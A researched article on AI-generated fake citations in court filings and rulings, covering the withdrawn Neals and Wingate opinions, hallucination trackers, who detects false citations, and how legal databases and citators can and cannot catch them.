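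In July 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings within a day of each other. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked House Bill 1193, a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges in October to ask whether they had used AI. They answered through the office that administers the federal courts.

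| | Neals, *In re CorMedix* | Wingate, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed ruling | June 30, 2025 | July 20, 2025 |
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool and purpose | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, to pull together public material from the docket for a draft |
| Review skipped | Several levels, including citation-checking software | The same |
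| Who reported the errors | CorMedix's lawyers, July 22 | The state's lawyers, July 22 |
| What changed | A written ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and stricter review | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printouts of all cited cases |

According to Neals (2025), the intern broke both the judge's and the law school's rules, but the judge had given his rule only orally. Wingate (2025) does not say that the clerk broke any rule. Both judges wrote that an early draft had been docketed by mistake before anyone reviewed it. If so, the errors got through because nobody ran the judges' checks, rather than because the checks missed them.

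These are the judges' own accounts, and no court has tested them. They are also not entirely independent, since both letters contain the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." (The correspondence has slips of its own. Grassley's letter to Neals has a footnote that names Wingate as the judge in *CorMedix*, and Wingate gives the wrong year in his own case number, twice.)

CorMedix's lawyers found that Neals had attributed quotations to decisions that do not contain them. He had also reversed the outcomes of three cases he cited, writing that the courts had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. This mistake was important because his own opinion denied a motion to dismiss. All of these cases exist, so checking only whether they were real would not have caught the errors.

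Grassley's (2025) letter to Neals describes two further errors that a reader could spot without legal research. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had not made, including a claim that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". The company's lawyers checked the sources Neals had cited and did not find the statements there.

The opinion was public for 23 days, during which it was already being cited as authority in another case, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. An excerpt of the lawyers' letter on The Volokh Conspiracy identifies a parallel shareholder suit against Outlook Therapeutics in the same court, where the errors had come up in the briefs. Lawyers can cite a false quotation as law as soon as it appears in a judge's opinion, whereas one in a lawyer's brief must first get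 past a judge.

Neals issued a new opinion on August 19 and again refused to dismiss the suit. Grassley complained that it did not mention the withdrawn opinion, but Neals pointed to a footnote that does.

Wingate's order contained stranger errors, which the state's lawyers reported within two days. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, lists them from the later appeal decision. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties, relied on declarations from four people who appear nowhere in the record, and attributed four phrases to House Bill 1193 that are not in it. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, reports that one of the supposed plaintiffs was the Mississippi Library Association.

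Wingate replaced the order on July 23 and removed the original from public view. When the state asked him to restore it to the docket, he refused, called the mistakes "clerical" and wrote that no further explanation was warranted. In his letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) contrasted this with another case in Wingate's court, in which a magistrate judge had ordered a lawyer to explain false citations under oath.

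The corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit case that does not exist. Grassley's summary of the state's complaint lists errors in the parties, the statute, the facts and the declarations, but does not mention a false case. The state's lawyers knew the parties and their own statute, so those errors would have stood out on a first reading. A made-up decision from another circuit looks like any other citation until someone searches for it. The news site Mississippi Today questioned the citation that same month, but the order stayed as it was.

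Wingate's new rule would catch this error, because nobody can print a nonexistent case from Westlaw. Neals's rule targets the source of the error and depends on interns and clerks obeying it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* adds that the federal courts' interim guidance, issued on July 31, 2025, allows staff to experiment with AI and suggests they consider whether to disclose its use.

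On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit removed Wingate from the Mississippi case. Law360's *'Grave Errors': 5th Circ. Boots Judge After AI 'Botch Job'* quotes the court calling his rulings "sloppy edicts". The court also vacated the longer-lasting injunction he had since issued against House Bill 1193, citing the fabrications and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction. Although the plaintiffs had not written the false order, they lost their injunction, and Mississippi can enforce the law while a new judge takes up the case.

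## Who files false citations, and who notices them

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who teaches at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of court decisions about hallucinated material. The list had 2,334 entries in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin started it in April 2025, after noticing while teaching that little data existed on the problem.

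Each entry is a decision, so a ruling on one misquoted case counts the same as a ruling on twenty invented ones, and a lawsuit with two such rulings can appear twice. Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated content. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, but he includes some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, and calls this a judgment call. He does not try to cover citations that people made up themselves, though a few have probably got in, because courts often infer AI use from the errors alone. One entry, *Gharavi v. Google*, concerns a nonexistent Wisconsin case that came from the research service Bloomberg Law. The court considered this an innocent mistake and denied sanctions.

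The list has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. In October 2026, Demir reported 2,203, including 1,264 from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older decisions after Bloomberg's report.

This matters for the apparent decline in 2026. Robert reports 462 decisions in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. He may be right, but a 23 percent rise would bring the third-quarter figure level with the first, and the figure for 2025 and earlier rose by about a third after 2025 ended.

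The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law. Fewer recorded decisions could therefore mean either that filings contain fewer errors or that people notice fewer of them.

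Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered." His list is short compared with the number of briefs that courts receive. But for most of those briefs, no one has published a check of the citations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how many contain errors.

### The people and firms on the list

About 60 percent of the 1,058 American cases on the list at the start of June 2026 involved self-represented litigants, and 40 percent involved lawyers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The split has hardly changed as the list has grown. In October 2025, 160 cases involved self-represented litigants and 114 involved lawyers, or 58 percent to 42. A year later, the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted 885 and 587 among 1,492 American entries, or 59 percent to 39, with the rest involving experts, judges and others.

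Self-represented litigants account for a similar share of cases in Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected British cases, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64 percent of them to people without lawyers and 18 percent to lawyers, and classes the other 18 percent as mixed or unclear. Nearly half of the entries come from the Employment Tribunal and the First-tier Tribunal, where many people represent themselves.

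Comparing the error rates of self-represented litigants and lawyers would require knowing how many filings each group submitted and how many of those someone checked, which these figures don't include. They do show that lawyers file false citations despite their training and the risk of losing their licenses. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers' use of AI has also grown. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier.

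*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, by Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, gives the most detailed description of the lawyers. Pfefferkorn read the court orders in the 114 American cases involving lawyers that were on Charlotin's list in October 2025, and looked up the firms. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 in total. Of these, 65 were solo practices and 51 had 2 to 25 lawyers, so about 90 percent were small. Only seven had more than 100 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent. The rest were bankruptcies, family cases and other matters that don't have two clear sides.

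Small firms may make more of these errors because they have less time and fewer people to check a draft. But Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so such firms would be common in any sample of lawyers. Their errors may also be caught more often. A solo lawyer who sues a company or a city will often face a larger legal team with a Westlaw subscription, while a false citation from that team would go to an opponent with less time to look it up. The sample could therefore overstate the share of small plaintiffs' firms, by an amount that can't be determined from the sample itself.

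Five lawyers were involved in more than one of the 114 cases, and courts called out one of them, a New York family lawyer named William Panichi, four times in 30 days.

Courts usually don't learn which AI tool a lawyer used. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases include the tool's name, and 18 of those involved some version of ChatGPT. Westlaw's AI tools came second with six. Vaquill AI found a similar pattern a year later. Of 587 entries involving lawyers, 117 include a tool's name. About half of those involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, and between 30 and 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT's lead probably reflects its popularity. The named tools are also not a random sample, since a court normally learns which tool a lawyer used only if the lawyer admits it.

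### Why every count is a minimum

Lexis and Westlaw put warnings on decisions that discuss fake citations, which gives two more counts to compare with Charlotin's. UNC Law Library collected all three counts in the first days of June 2026.

| List | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charlotin, American entries | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
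| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three lists have similar numbers of federal decisions. Westlaw has about 90 percent as many as Charlotin, but less than half as many state decisions. One likely reason is that many state trial court rulings never enter the commercial databases, while Charlotin also takes referrals from readers. The totals don't show how much the lists overlap. If Lexis has flagged decisions that Charlotin missed, the true total is higher than 1,058.

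All three lists are drawn from written rulings. A false citation can reach them only if someone notices it, a judge mentions it in a ruling, and the ruling becomes available to whoever compiles the list. The proportion that makes it through each step is unknown, but if it were half, the lists would cover only an eighth of all false citations.

A lawyer cited two nonexistent cases and a false quotation in *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) recounts that the lawyer denied using AI and later said the cases came from another brief, which could no longer be found. If that is true, the same fake cases had already appeared in an earlier brief, perhaps without anyone objecting.

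In the New York bankruptcy case *In re Prince Global Holdings*, opposing lawyers noticed hallucinated cases in an emergency motion and told the side that had filed it, which then reported its own errors to the court. If that side had quietly withdrawn the motion instead, the judge might have had no reason to write about the false citations. Rule 11 encourages this by allowing 21 days to withdraw a faulty document.

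### Who noticed first

A search found no studies that sort these cases by who first noticed the error. Charlotin's list has no column for it. Pfefferkorn included cases in which the opposing lawyer, the court or both had identified the errors, but did not separate them. Thomson Reuters found 22 cases from about a month in the summer of 2025 in which "courts or opposing parties" had discovered citations to nonexistent cases, but also did not separate the two. Bloomberg Government reports that opponents often point out the fakes and that judges sometimes find them, but gives no numbers.

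Court filings are dated, so a researcher could check whether an opponent's brief or a judge's order was the first document on the docket to question a citation. Published opinions alone would be a poor substitute, because who caught an error can affect whether it leads to a published opinion. Appeals courts sometimes publish a ruling to warn other lawyers, and an error that the opponent missed makes a better warning. But an opponent's motion for sanctions forces a judge to rule on an error that the judge might otherwise have ignored. The known cases therefore show how opponents and courts find false citations, but not which of them finds more.

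### Opponents

An opposing lawyer has a strong motive to check citations. Showing that a precedent does not exist removes an argument and makes a judge suspicious of the rest of the brief. It can also help the lawyer's side recover legal fees. At the end of 2025, a court in Cook County, Illinois, ordered a law firm and one of its lawyers to pay a combined $59,500 in opponents' legal fees over a brief for the Chicago Housing Authority, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. The brief had misrepresented the law 14 times. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty*, an opinion piece, recommends routinely asking for the cost of debunking false research.

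Opponents are also well placed to notice false citations. They usually receive the brief before a judge studies it, know the area of law, and have to answer the brief anyway. Most lawyers can search Westlaw or Lexis, which is how Avianca's lawyers confirmed their suspicions in *Mata*. Self-represented litigants usually can't, and Liu and colleagues point out that people without subscriptions are at a disadvantage in checking citations. Free databases such as CourtListener lack many real cases, so a person who relies on one can't assume that a missing case is fake.

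Filers do not always correct false citations when someone points them out. Heidi Rochon Hafer, a Texas lawyer, was representing herself and her sister in an appeal over a fraudulent transfer when she cited cases that did not exist. The other side pointed this out in its first brief. The appeals court found that she had not meant to deceive anyone, but that she had failed to explain or correct the citations even after that brief, according to Texas Lawbook. Lee would count her as self-represented, even though she is a lawyer. In New York's *LeTennier* case, the lawyer filed many of the 23 fake citations in the appeal papers after learning of the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the lawyer's defense at oral argument was that 90 percent of the citations were accurate.

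Some opponents miss false citations in briefs filed against them. One example is *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over her pay and lost. Her lawyer wrote the appeal briefs with the help of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Presiding Justice Edmon found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words.

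Noland's brief cited one of the apparently invented cases, *Goldstine v. Liberty Mutual*, in calling for sanctions against the owners' lawyer, Michael Yadegari. Yadegari had asked to postpone the trial because, he swore, an SUV had run him over while he was riding a scooter. The brief described *Goldstine* as a case in which a court had punished similar baseless claims of hardship. Yadegari also represented the owners on appeal and had good reason to look up a case cited to justify punishing him, but his side seems to have learned of the fakes only when the court ordered Noland's lawyer to explain them.

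The owners won anyway. Noland mainly argued that the trial judge had no power to consider their second request for judgment without a trial, but a real California Supreme Court decision, *Le Francois v. Goel*, had already settled that point against her. With a precedent that strong, the owners' side could answer her brief without reading the cases it cited.

The owners then asked for all of their legal fees from the appeal. Edmon refused because they had not alerted the court to the fabricated citations and had not submitted a sworn statement of the fees. It is therefore unclear whether an opponent who missed the fakes but documented the fees would get anything. Noland's lawyer had to pay $10,000, all of it to the court.

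A Texas judge had criticized a city for a similar lapse two months earlier. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), Karina Elizondo accused the city of firing her for discriminatory reasons. The city asked the federal court to dismiss her discrimination claims because she lacked a required letter from the agency that handles such complaints. Six days later, her lawyer, Edward Piña, responded with a brief that misstated the holdings of four cases and got their case numbers, dates, reporters and pages wrong. It also confused state courts with federal ones. The brief's only accurate citation was to a case the city had already cited.

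Judge Marina Garcia Marmolejo noticed the errors and ordered Piña to explain them. He discovered that his law clerk had used AI, and admitted he had read the draft but not examined the cases. The judge fined him $2,500. She also wrote that the city "could have flagged these fictitious citations" in a reply or a supplemental filing. She did not punish the city, but warned that such errors might otherwise go undetected and lead to "an outcome unsupported by law." The errors were particularly easy for the city's lawyers to spot, since they knew one of the five citations was their own and could have compared the rest with it.

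False citations are easiest to miss on points that neither side disputes. The ones in *Dec* appeared in the section on the standard of review, which describes how closely an appeals court should examine the decision below. Nobody disputed the standard, so the government's lawyers had little reason to check the cases cited for it. The Seventh Circuit still wrote that their failure to notice "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree."

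Opponents can also miss false citations when each concentrates on its own part of a brief. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, a woman who tripped on a loose brick sued the city and a landowner. Her appeal brief cited at least three cases that appear to be fictitious and misrepresented ten others. At the argument in 2026, the judges asked both opponents why they hadn't said so. According to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the city's lawyer answered that she had read the brief but concentrated on the part about the city. Judge Valerie Brathwaite Nelson told the lawyers that anyone who had read the brief and looked at the cases would have noticed.

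Whether opponents should have to check citations is a harder question than these judges suggest. Lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but UIC Law Library notes that they have no general duty to investigate every filing from the other side. Such a duty would make the innocent side's client pay for checking the offender's work. The argument for it is that opponents already read the brief and can usually look up a case with less effort than anyone except the lawyer who cited it. Fee awards are a reasonable compromise because they pay opponents who find false citations without punishing those who don't. They work less well against self-represented litigants with no money, and they offer little to government lawyers, whose salaries stay the same either way.

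### Judges and their clerks

Judges and clerks have a different reason to open a cited case, since they may have to explain it in a ruling. They can also recognize false citations to their own court. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, an immigration appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided in June 2026, about half of the cases in the opening brief did not exist or were falsely labeled as Seventh Circuit decisions. The judges could trace almost none of the quotations to a real case. They also found false statements about the testimony and the immigration judge's findings, according to Ancel Glink's *Seventh Circuit Sanctions Attorney for Filing Brief with AI Hallucinations* (2026). To find those, the court had to compare the brief with the hearing record, which no case law database contains.

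The lawyer who signed the brief had not reviewed it. He said another lawyer, who had not formally joined the case, had written it with AI. So the brief's writer, its signer and the government's lawyers all missed the errors before the court found them. At oral argument the judges asked the government's lawyer whether her side should have noticed the errors, and indicated that it could have been more diligent. The signer had to pay $5,000, and the court warned the lawyer who had written the brief.

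Other appeals courts have found fakes in the same way. The Tenth Circuit found multiple nonexistent cases in a brief by a litigant named Amarsingh and ordered her to explain them. She admitted that ChatGPT had generated seven of the citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*.

A court can also notice a possible problem with a filing without resolving it. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal judge in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff about AI but did not determine whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, which identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresented authorities. Judges have some reason not to investigate further, because identifying a motion's false citations won't change the result if the motion fails for another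 reason.

Judges often complain about the time this takes but rarely say how much. Edmon wrote that the court had spent "excessive time" trying to track down Noland's authorities and then researching the issues without her lawyer's help. Garcia Marmolejo wrote that her division, one of the busiest in the country, had "scant resources to spare" for the task. Neither gave a number of hours. The fine in *Noland* is at best a rough guide to the cost, because Edmon set it by looking at earlier penalties for frivolous appeals. Courts had based those largely on the estimated cost of processing the whole appeal, and Edmon kept the fine low because the lawyer was sorry.

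The time a clerk needs to check a brief's citations depends on what the clerk checks. Suppose that looking up whether a case exists takes two minutes and reading enough of it to confirm a holding takes fifteen. For a brief with 20 citations, the first check would take 40 minutes and the second five hours. Both sides file briefs, so the full check would take more than a working day per motion, before the clerk started on the ruling. A clerk with many pending motions is likely to check only that the cases exist, or to read only those that could decide the outcome.

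Responding to a false citation also takes a judge time. Garcia Marmolejo had to write an order describing the errors, wait for Piña's response, research how other judges had handled similar cases and write a second order, which came two months after Piña filed the brief. Bloomberg Government reports that Magistrate Judge Lee Dunst, who found five nonexistent cases in a motion in New York, complained that he had to study the case law on lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure." A judge who suspects a false citation therefore has a practical reason to disregard it without comment, in which case it never reaches Charlotin's list.

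## What legal databases and citators can and cannot catch

A clerk or opposing lawyer who doubts a citation usually looks it up on Westlaw or Lexis. Each service has a collection of court decisions and a citator. To check whether a case exists, the user searches the collection by volume and page and sees what is there. The citator is designed to report whether a known case is still good law, meaning that no later court has overruled or undermined it, and not to detect fabricated cases.

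### How a citator works

Frank Shepard, a publishing salesman, invented the first citator in the 1870s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. Westlaw introduced KeyCite as a competitor in the 1990s. To build a citator, a publisher notes which earlier cases each new decision cites and lists the new decision under each of them. If the later court criticized, limited or overruled the earlier case, the publisher also adds a warning.

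The warning is usually a colored symbol with a short phrase such as "distinguished by". Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, explains that Shepard's takes its phrases from a fixed, ranked vocabulary, while KeyCite draws on the language of the decisions. Westlaw also divides a ruling into numbered points of law, called headnotes, and counts the later cases that cite each one. The *Mata* ruling, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, has 43 headnotes in its 2025 Westlaw printout. Eight later cases had cited the headnote stating that a fake opinion is not "existing law".

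Checking a case in a citator takes seconds. Jenkins Law Library's *Case Verification* tells users to type "KC:" before a citation on Westlaw or "shep:" on Lexis. Interpreting a warning takes longer, because a later court may have criticized the case on an issue unrelated to the lawyer's argument. Vanderbilt University Library therefore advises reading the decisions behind the warning. A result with no warning is even harder to interpret, because later courts may have approved of the case or never mentioned it.

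### Three lookups

What a user sees depends on what is wrong with the citation.

| Citation | Decision at that address | What the citator covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | None | Nothing |
| *Petersen v. Iran Air*, 905 F. Supp. 2d 121 (D.D.C. 2012) | *United States v. ISS Marine Services* | Later treatment of *ISS Marine* |
| *Fox v. Vice*, 563 U.S. 826 (2011), with an invented quotation | *Fox v. Vice* | Later treatment of *Fox*, but not the quotation |

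Liu and colleagues made the first citation by corrupting a real one. No decision has that citation, so a search for it returns nothing, and a careful user will question it. Schwartz also found nothing when he entered the citation for *Varghese* on a free website. Castel found that the cited page falls within a real decision that starts 48 pages earlier. A lookup tool that recognizes only the first page of each decision would miss that decision, which may be why Schwartz's search failed.

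*Petersen*, one of the six opinions that ChatGPT invented for Schwartz, is more deceptive. Its citation leads to a real opinion from the right court and year, but the case is *ISS Marine*. Someone who enters the citation in a citator and looks only for a red flag may conclude that *Petersen* is good law. The fake opinion also had a Lexis number, which belongs to *United States v. Baker*, a Michigan case. Two citations for the same decision should lead to the same text, so comparing them would have exposed the fake even to someone who ignored the case names.

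Searching by name can mislead too. UNC Law Library points out that there is a real *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, decided in 2008 by the same Manhattan court that heard *Mata*. It is unrelated to the invented case, but a hurried reader who saw it in the search results could mistake it for the one in the brief.

The third citation comes from an appeal over penalties against a lawyer in a credit reporting case. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 fabricated quotations in the reply brief, four of them attributed to *Fox v. Vice*. Someone who looked up *Fox* would find the right name, court, year and page, and the citator record of a genuine Supreme Court decision. They would see no sign of a problem until they opened the opinion and searched for the quoted words.

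An exact search for a quoted sentence may fail even when the quotation is genuine, because lawyers mark small changes with square brackets and omissions with ellipses. Searching for a few distinctive words from the middle of the quotation works better.

Heather Hersh, the lawyer who signed the *Fletcher* brief, blamed summaries on public websites for its false quotations. Checking her explanation took far more work than looking up the cases. Elrod's court read the CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw summaries for every case she had cited and found none of the false quotations in them.

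Westlaw has a tool that checks all the citations in an uploaded brief, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026) notes that a lawyer must still confirm each error the tool flags.

### Tests of citator accuracy

Citators also make mistakes at the job they were built for. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a 2018 study in which Paul Hellyer compared Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. He examined 357 pairs of decisions in which at least one citator had labeled the later decision as negative toward the earlier one. All three gave a negative label in only 53 pairs, or 15 percent.

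Some of the disagreement could have come from false alarms, so Hellyer read the opinions and judged the relationships himself. Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabeled about a third of the relationships he judged negative, and BCite more than two thirds. The Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample. Every citator mislabeled at least one of those four, and one citator mislabeled three. Hellyer also found that a wrong label could cause errors in the entries for other cases.

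Hellyer counted only pairs that at least one citator had marked as negative. That would exclude most routine citations, so these figures don't mean that a third of all citator entries are wrong. The sample also excludes any negative treatment that all three citators missed, so the true share of missed warnings could be higher than a third.

Kirschenfeld tested whether the symbols and phrases in Shepard's and KeyCite matched what the later court had done, and found Shepard's slightly more accurate. Earlier comparisons generally concluded that each service had different weaknesses and that a careful researcher should use both. LexisNexis' more recent *Study Confirms Shepard's® Delivers More Citation Research Analysis Than KeyCite®* (2025) compares the company's own product with a competitor's, and its title refers to the amount of analysis, not its accuracy.

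Hellyer and Kirschenfeld both studied relationships between real decisions. Their results are a reason to read the later cases instead of trusting a citator's flag, but they don't show how often someone who checked an invented case in a citator would be misled.

### Why a real case can be missing

Failing to find a case in a database is weak evidence that the case is fabricated, unless the database should contain it. Even paid services have large gaps. State trial courts handle the overwhelming majority of American cases, but their opinions rarely reach Westlaw, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025).

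Other decisions are on Westlaw but are hard to get anywhere else. A citation such as 2022 WL 4637582 is a serial number assigned by Westlaw, and people without a subscription often can't tell whether the decision exists. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* credits this point to a lawyer who had filed false citations himself in *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*. It was a poor excuse, since he could have used Westlaw at a nearby law library during opening hours, but an opponent without a subscription does have trouble checking these citations. Most of the recent filings that Practice Source looked at in Charlotin's database included at least one invented Westlaw number.

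Free collections have more gaps. CourtListener lacked about a tenth of the citations in the older briefs that Liu and colleagues studied. In their smaller test set, it could not match 132 correct citations by address. Further searches there and on the web confirmed 40 of these, so some of the decisions were available under a different address or on another site.

Free copies can also be incomplete. In the Princeton tests, 19.9 percent of the opinions that automated checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers from the printed reporter. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search.

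A lawyer can exploit these gaps, knowingly or not. LoDuca's April 2023 affidavit describes *Shaboon v. Egyptair*, another case ChatGPT invented, as an unpublished opinion. The final "U" in its citation, 2013 IL App (1st) 111279-U, marks an unpublished order in Illinois, so the case's absence from a free website would have been easy to explain. That explanation would not work for *Varghese*, which had a *Federal Reporter* citation, and Castel's order of May 4, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, records that neither Westlaw nor Lexis had it.

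The chance that a missing citation is fake depends heavily on the database, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 1 percent of citations are invented, that a free database lacks a tenth of the real cases, and that a search never turns up an invented one. Out of 1,000 citations, 10 are fake and 99 are real but missing, so a missing citation has only about a 9 percent chance of being fake. If 6.57 percent of citations are invented, the rate Liu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.1, the chance rises to about 41 percent. With a database that lacks only one real case in a thousand, the chance would be about 91 percent at the lower rate of invention and 99 percent at the higher one. Automated checkers that flag every citation missing from a free database as fabricated therefore raise many false alarms.

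When the databases leave doubt, the next step is to ask the court that supposedly issued the decision, as Castel did with *Varghese*. Checking the docket number also helps. The one on *Miller v. United Airlines* belonged to *Vitale v. First Fidelity*, which three different judges had heard. Oddities in the text are less reliable evidence. Castel noted that Patrick Higginbotham, one of the judges listed on *Varghese*, sits on the Fifth Circuit, not the Eleventh. But Elrod, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge, points out that Higginbotham sometimes sits with the Eleventh as a visitor, so a real opinion could have listed him.

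Practice Source proposes that more courts require lawyers to attach copies of the unpublished decisions they cite, as a federal appellate rule already does. This would save opponents the cost of a subscription, but the copies could still be fake. LoDuca attached copies too, and ChatGPT had written six of them. The fake copies did make the fraud easier to expose, because they gave Castel docket numbers and judges' names to check.

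### Canada's free database

Canada has avoided much of this problem. CanLII, a nonprofit that the country's law societies maintain through their national federation, publishes judgments from all Canadian courts for free. Liu and colleagues report that its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association*, 2025 HRTO 2715, the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario wrote that checking whether AI-cited cases exist takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American judge could not fairly expect the same check from a self-represented litigant.

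The citation format also helps. "2025 HRTO 2715" consists of the year, the tribunal's initials and a serial number, so it doesn't depend on a private publisher. If a recent Canadian decision is missing from CanLII, that is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't exist, though the evidence is much weaker for a case from the 1980s.

Free access removes the best excuse for not checking a citation, but it does not make anyone run the search. The tribunal had reason to mention CanLII only because the question of AI-cited cases had come up. Free access also lets people who could not otherwise afford it read the whole judgment and check whether it supports the point it is cited for, not just whether it exists.

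### What happened to the fake *Varghese* opinion

Databases can also spread a false case. When Castel issued his sanctions ruling on June 22, 2023, he attached the fake *Varghese* opinion as an appendix and used a watermark to tell readers not to cite or quote it as legal authority. According to a librarian's account for UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both included the full text of the appendix with the ruling and linked its citations, as they would for a genuine opinion.

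Many of those citations were also false. For example, the fake opinion cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital* with the volume and page number of *Gibbs v. Maxwell House*, a real decision that has no connection to the argument. A link based on those numbers would presumably have opened *Gibbs*.

The librarian emailed contacts at the database companies the next morning but doubts that this made much difference. Within a few days both companies had removed the text, added disclaimers and put an image of the fake opinion in its place. People can still read the image, but a text search won't find its words and it has no citations to link. The 2025 Westlaw printout is consistent with this account, because it has only page numbers where the appendix should be.

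By June 2026 both services had a routine for rulings that discuss false citations. They leave the citations in the text because they are part of the ruling, but try not to link them to anything, and they put a notice at the top. In its notice, Westlaw warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and adds that they are not attributable to the court. The notice usually appears within a day or two after Westlaw adds the ruling to its database.

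Westlaw's wording suits a case like *Mata*, in which a judge describes a lawyer's mistakes, but it would be wrong for a ruling like Wingate's, in which the court itself relied on a nonexistent case.

In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a notice, marked with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark, that warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid". The company also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see whether the error was an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation or an invented holding. Labels for the last two would be especially useful, because a reader can't see those errors by looking up the case.

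Some faults remained. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis had both occasionally linked a fake case to the real case at the same citation. Lexis designed its new system to prevent this, although LexisNexis (2025) had already described Shepard's in August 2025 as ensuring that unverified citations had no links. Changes to the notices can also disrupt research. The librarian discovered Westlaw's new wording only because an automatic search for the old wording stopped finding new cases.

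A more basic limit of the notices is that someone must first recognize a citation as false. They work well for rulings that punish a lawyer for fake citations, because the judge has already checked them. An opinion with an unnoticed false citation is more dangerous and may carry no warning.

### Could a fake case become law?

Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, argues that invented cases could gain real authority. In *Ghosts at the Gate* (2025), she compares them to Agloe, a town in upstate New York that began as a fiction. According to the University of Miami's *Law school professor calls for caution and care when using AI* (2025), the General Drafting Company put Agloe on a map in the 1930s to catch anyone who copied its work. When Agloe appeared on a Rand McNally map, General Drafting threatened to sue. But Rand McNally could point to a real Agloe there, which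 existed because people had seen the name on a respected map.

Frohock fears that lawyers and judges could do the same for an invented case by repeating and relying on it. Cronkite News (2025) quotes her warning that a hallucination might appear in a court order and "sway an actual dispute between actual parties." That has already happened in the San Diego dispute over Kyra and the Georgia divorce case.

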